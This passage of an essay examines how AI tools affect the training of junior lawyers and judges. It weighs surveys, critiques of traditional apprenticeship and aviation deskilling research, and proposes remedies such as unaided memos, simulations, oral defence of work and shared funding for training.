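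At one point LexisNexis describes the 2% as lawyers who believe that AI strengthens their learning, which is a much broader statement than "mainly strengthens". Someone who thinks that AI helps with some skills and harms others could reject the narrower wording. LexisNexis also describes the 72% once as a skills gap and once as a concern that juniors who use AI will struggle. AI did not necessarily cause the gap, since a partner could have complained about juniors' reasoning in 2015. LexisNexis sells legal AI, and the remedy it promotes, treating AI as a "thinking partner", involves using more of it. Of those surveyed, 65% supported that remedy and 52% supported exercises in checking AI output against authoritative sources.

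The closest US figures come from students. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *2026 Law Student Pulse Survey* (2026), which had 1,874 respondents in April, 74% agreed that over-reliance on AI could make them struggle to develop critical legal skills. That statement is hard to disagree with, because "over-reliance" already means relying too much. Respondents also answered a more informative question about how AI would affect people early in their careers over the next two or three years. More expected a negative effect than a positive one, both on independent judgement (55% to 24%) and on core skills (44% to 30%). More than half of the respondents were first-year students, who have seen little of legal practice.

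Practising US lawyers seem less worried. In the Law360 survey, firm lawyers ranked the loss of basic work for new lawyers third among their concerns, behind wrong answers and malpractice claims. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), based on more than 700 responses, concludes that AI is "not eroding skills".

All these surveys measure opinion. None of the respondents did a legal task with or without AI as part of the survey, and people are poor judges of how AI affects their learning, as the Middlebury students' guesses showed. The surveys are good evidence that firms will find support for changing how they train juniors, but a firm cannot use them to find out whether its juniors are getting worse.

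### How good was the old training?

A firm that wants to preserve the old training should ask whether it worked. Jordan Teague, a law firm partner, argues in Bloomberg Law's *Legal Mentorship Was Already Broken. AI Just Made It Obvious* (2026) that it worked unevenly and largely by accident. Juniors opened an old document, saved it under a new name and revised it. Firms liked this arrangement because they could bill for it, but whether anyone explained the corrections depended on which partner had time.

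David Wilkins, a Harvard law professor, argues in *The training crisis*, an essay with Anthea Roberts for the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, that nobody has ever shown that exhausted associates reading documents at 3 a.m. in a windowless warehouse learn to recognise privileged material efficiently. Runyon (2026), in *How AI is hollowing out the legal profession's judgment pipeline*, reports that Lorie Almon, who chairs the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, thinks the profession inferred causation from correlation. Good lawyers had all done years of drudgery, so people assumed that the drudgery had made them good. It may have helped make them good, or they may have learned from a few hard cases and one patient partner.

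AI can also give junior lawyers faster and more detailed feedback than a busy partner can. A partner might return a memo after a week with "tighten this" in the margin, while a tool can explain within a minute why an argument fails and then set another exercise. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed in-class active learning. That trial did not involve lawyers, and a tool's instant feedback on a memo may be wrong about the law. However, juniors often get no feedback at all, and AI feedback should be compared with what they actually get.

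This objection weakens the case for keeping every traditional task, but it doesn't show that firms can safely remove them all. If nobody knows which tasks taught judgement, a firm could easily remove the ones that did.

### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills should lapse. Few lawyers can now search printed law reports and their indexes quickly, and clients are no worse off. A firm or court needs to keep a skill if people use it to notice when the tool is wrong, or to do urgent work when the tool fails.

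| Skill | Needed to notice errors? | Needed when the tool fails? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching printed law reports | No | Only if every database fails too | Let it lapse |
| Formatting citations | No, because other software can check them | No, because anyone can do it slowly | Let it lapse |
| Reading a judgment closely | Yes, to catch a wrong summary | Yes | Keep it |
| Sensing that a fact or authority is missing | Yes | Yes | Keep it |
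| Drafting an urgent application from scratch | Partly | Yes | Keep it in enough people to cover an emergency |

The last row shows that not every lawyer in a firm needs to keep every skill. If the system fails on the afternoon before an eviction, a firm of 200 needs only a few people who can write the application unaided. But anyone who signs off AI research needs to be able to notice what is missing from it.

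The test applies to skills, and a task can be worth keeping even if the skill it most obviously uses is not. Nobody needs to be good at reducing 400 pages to one if a tool does it better. But if juniors learn to notice gaps in a file by summarising it, a firm that stops giving them this work has to teach that skill some other way.

### Unaided practice for beginners

Some reformers would teach beginners to reason without AI before introducing it. In *Honing legal judgment*, Runyon (2026) outlines a law school version in which students do core exercises without AI in the first year, use it for research with compulsory checking in the second, and work with it under supervision in a residency in the third.

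Mittal offers chess as a precedent. Almost every elite player grew up training with chess engines, but Gukesh Dommaraju's trainer kept him from using them early in his development, and Gukesh became world champion in 2024 at 18. One champion is weak evidence, especially when so many of his rivals grew up using them.

Better evidence comes from the school mathematics experiment mentioned earlier. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), an AI tutor designed to guide students rather than just give them answers largely avoided the harm that unrestricted AI did. This supports keeping ready-made answers away from beginners while they practise, but not a year-long ban on AI, which would also remove the tutor.

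A ban on student use of AI would be hard to enforce. In the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 57% of students used AI for academic work several times a week or more, and one first-year wrote that fear of accusations had led students to hide their use. A school can more easily run a supervised three-hour session every fortnight, in which students get a file and some cases but no AI, and let them use an AI tutor between sessions.

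A junior can write her own analysis before she opens the tool. Mittal recommends drafting "the analytical skeleton" first. Grey gives similar advice in *Legal artificial intelligence is creating a hidden writing problem*, arguing that lawyers discover their conclusions by writing them down. Grey suggests that once the lawyer has a theory, she ask the AI to "fight" her and poke holes in it.

For the eviction case, an associate might take 20 minutes to write the skeleton. She would note that the question is notice, the likely evidence is in the messages, and the weak point is that the tenant never asked for a repair. She then compares her skeleton with the tool's memo. She learns something specific if the memo includes a defence she missed, and catches an error if it omits one she raised. No trial has tested this routine on lawyers, but it is still the remedy to try first because it takes little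 time and leaves a dated page that a supervisor can read.

### Simulations and defending a memo aloud

If live cases no longer give juniors enough practice, firms could use invented ones. Tuke (2026), in *Broken Ladder*, calls for "flight simulators" in which juniors can make mistakes on imaginary transactions. Stanford Law School has built a simulator with AI agents modelled on senior lawyers. Megan Ma, who directs the lab behind it, says in the ABA Task Force on Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Year 2 Report on the Impact of AI on the Practice of Law* (2025), "We effectively downloaded their brains." That overstates what the agents do, which is imitate a lawyer's manner and reasoning, but a junior could negotiate against one 30 times before meeting a real opponent.

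Roberts and Wilkins doubt that simulation is enough, because people pay closer attention when a client's money or freedom is at stake. Pilots train extensively in simulators but must still fly as co-pilots before they take command. Similarly, an associate might practise 30 simulated negotiations, then sit beside a partner at a real one and handle a single issue herself.

Firms can also ask associates to defend their work aloud. Teague proposes reviews in which associates explain their assumptions, the trade-offs they made and how they checked the result. A partner could take 15 minutes, allow no notes and ask three questions about the eviction memo:

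- Which fact would change your conclusion?
- What is the landlord's best case, and why does it not apply?
- What if the tenant had complained to the caretaker instead?

The memo does not answer the last question, so the associate has to reason about it on the spot.

The partner needs a check like this because a finished memo reveals little about what its author can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This gap does not prove that AI harmed anyone, because weaker participants may have asked more often. But the helped group's earlier scores were 0.22 items a minute higher than what they could later do alone, while the other group's earlier scores were slightly lower than what they could later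 do.

Oral questions reward people who speak confidently, so a written answer to one new question, completed in the same room, would suit a nervous associate better.

### Courses for students and judges

Law schools are under pressure to require courses on AI. ABA Journal's *New lawyers are expected to be AI savvy, new study shows* reports that 76% of attorneys expected graduates to be able to check the citations in AI-generated work. Only 11% of faculty said their school required professors to take AI training, but the sample was small (79 faculty members, according to TaxProf Blog), so that is about nine people. Among students in the Thomson Reuters Institute survey, 32% disagreed that their school was giving them the AI skills they would need, and 48% said the rules on AI varied by professor.

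A course can teach students where a tool tends to fail and how to check its output, but they still need legal knowledge to recognise a bad argument, so a good course would spend much of its time on law. Runyon describes "attack-the-draft" drills, proposed by the former law professor Kevin Lee, in which students look for missing authority, weak inferences and law from the wrong jurisdiction. A school could grade the drills by the share of planted errors each student finds and the number of correct passages the student wrongly changes. The school could then tell whether the course works, which it could not learn from a satisfaction survey.

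Judges seem to want more AI training than they get. In the Northwestern survey, 45.5% of federal judges said that court administrators had not offered them AI training, and 15.7% were unsure. Three in four of those offered training attended, so only about 29% of respondents had taken any.

More training will not necessarily make judges less dependent on AI. In Pakistan, targeted training greatly increased how often judges used JudgeGPT. Courts should teach judges to use AI well, but also give them regular practice at deciding without it. Such practice matters particularly for judges because nobody marks up their drafts. A judge may learn that she overlooked something only if the losing party appeals, and most do not.

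### What airlines learned about manual flying

Airlines have dealt with deskilling for longer than law firms have. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010), whose study Cline cites, found that how well airline pilots flew by hand depended on how much they had done it recently, not on their total career hours. If lawyers are similar, a partner with 25 years of experience can still lose a skill she hasn't used since 2024.

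The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to such concerns in 2013 with a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly manually. Airlines also test pilots' proficiency periodically. Cline points out that lawyers have nothing comparable. American professional rules require competence, which since 2012 has included keeping up with the benefits and risks of technology, but they do not require anyone to practise without it.

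It is not obvious which skills to practise. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), Casner and colleagues (2014) found that automation left pilots' hand skills largely intact but did more harm to their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. This is hard to reconcile fully with Ebbatson's result, although pilots' hand skills may decline slightly while their ability to diagnose failures declines more.

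For a lawyer, typing a memo unaided is like operating a machine's controls. Framing the question, noticing that a line of cases is missing and deciding where to look next are closer to diagnosing a fault. A partner who is given the five relevant cases and writes them up herself mainly practises writing. An unaided exercise should therefore start with a raw file and an open question.

Practising without AI is harder for lawyers than practising without autopilot is for pilots. A pilot can fly by hand for ten minutes in clear weather, with a colleague beside her and the autopilot ready, at almost no risk to the passengers. A legal memo takes hours, and a client may depend on it. A firm can get some of the same safety by having the lawyer finish the memo without AI, then running the AI tool before the memo goes out. The client benefits from both, and the firm learns what each missed.

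### The price of one memo in ten

Suppose a research memo takes ten hours without AI and six with it, and a firm requires every associate to write one memo in ten without AI. Ten memos then take 64 hours instead of 60, so the time saved falls from 40% to 36%.

An associate who writes 50 memos a year would write five without AI, which would take 20 extra hours and cost $6,000 at $300 an hour. The saving from AI falls in proportion to the share of memos written without it. The firm might ask a trainee to write half of her memos without AI, which would cut the saving from 40% to 20%, and a partner to write one in 20, which would cut it to 38%.

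The rule adds more time as tools improve. If AI cuts a memo from ten hours to two, doing one memo in ten unaided brings the average to 2.8 hours. That is still a large saving, 72% instead of 80%, but an associate who writes 50 memos a year now spends 140 hours on them instead of 100. Firms will then be tempted to drop the rule just as the tool's remaining errors become harder to see. A fixed number of unaided memos, such as five a year, would at least keep the added time from growing if cheaper memos lead clients to order more of them.

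No study shows that one in ten is enough or that one in 30 is too few. A firm can start with five memos a year, spread them out because recent practice seems to matter, and repeat the planted-error audit to see whether its reviewers still catch as many errors. It should also choose the memos at random before work begins, because busy associates would otherwise pick the easiest.

### Who pays

Under the old system, clients paid for training through their bills without seeing the cost. A client who knows that AI can help produce a memo in six hours will not happily pay for ten. Tuke says that clients "will not subsidise inefficiency" for the sake of training. Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* (2026) describes a report in which 41% of firms said that clients were scrutinising their pricing models more closely.

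The firm could instead bill six hours and absorb the other four, which it can probably afford. Tuke cites Thomson Reuters data suggesting that AI saves about 190 billable hours per lawyer each year, and the 20 hours in the example are roughly a tenth of that. Firms that charge fixed fees can fund training directly from the time they save, but firms that bill by the hour have already lost the revenue from that time and will find the extra hours harder to justify.

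Besides its cost, training has an incentive problem. Roberts and Wilkins point out that firms need trained lawyers but can hire them from other firms instead of training them. If one firm spends $6,000 a year on each associate's unaided practice and a rival spends nothing, the rival can use the savings to offer those associates higher salaries in their fourth year. Skipping the training makes sense for each firm, but if every firm does so, there will be no trained lawyers to hire.

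Runyon describes one way to share the cost of training lawyers. American hospitals can train young doctors partly because Medicare, the public health insurance programme, contributes about $15 billion a year. Lawyers have no such funding, so the proposal is a legal education fund that would take a small percentage of legal revenue and pay for supervised residencies, among other things. Lawyers practising alone and firms earning less than $500,000 a year would be exempt. The fund would stop large firms from avoiding the cost by poaching lawyers trained elsewhere, but it would need agreement among law schools, employers and state courts, which have rarely coordinated anything of this kind.

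Many American lawyers must already complete hours of continuing education each year, often by listening to lectures. As a smaller first step, a regulator could let them spend a few of those hours working unaided on a closed file, with written feedback. Every firm would bear a similar cost, and no client would pay for it.

Courts have a better reason than firms to fund practice themselves, because a judge may stay for 20 years and the court will benefit from the skill it maintains. But if her managers add five cases a year for her to decide without AI and don't take any others off her list, tenants will wait longer for a hearing.
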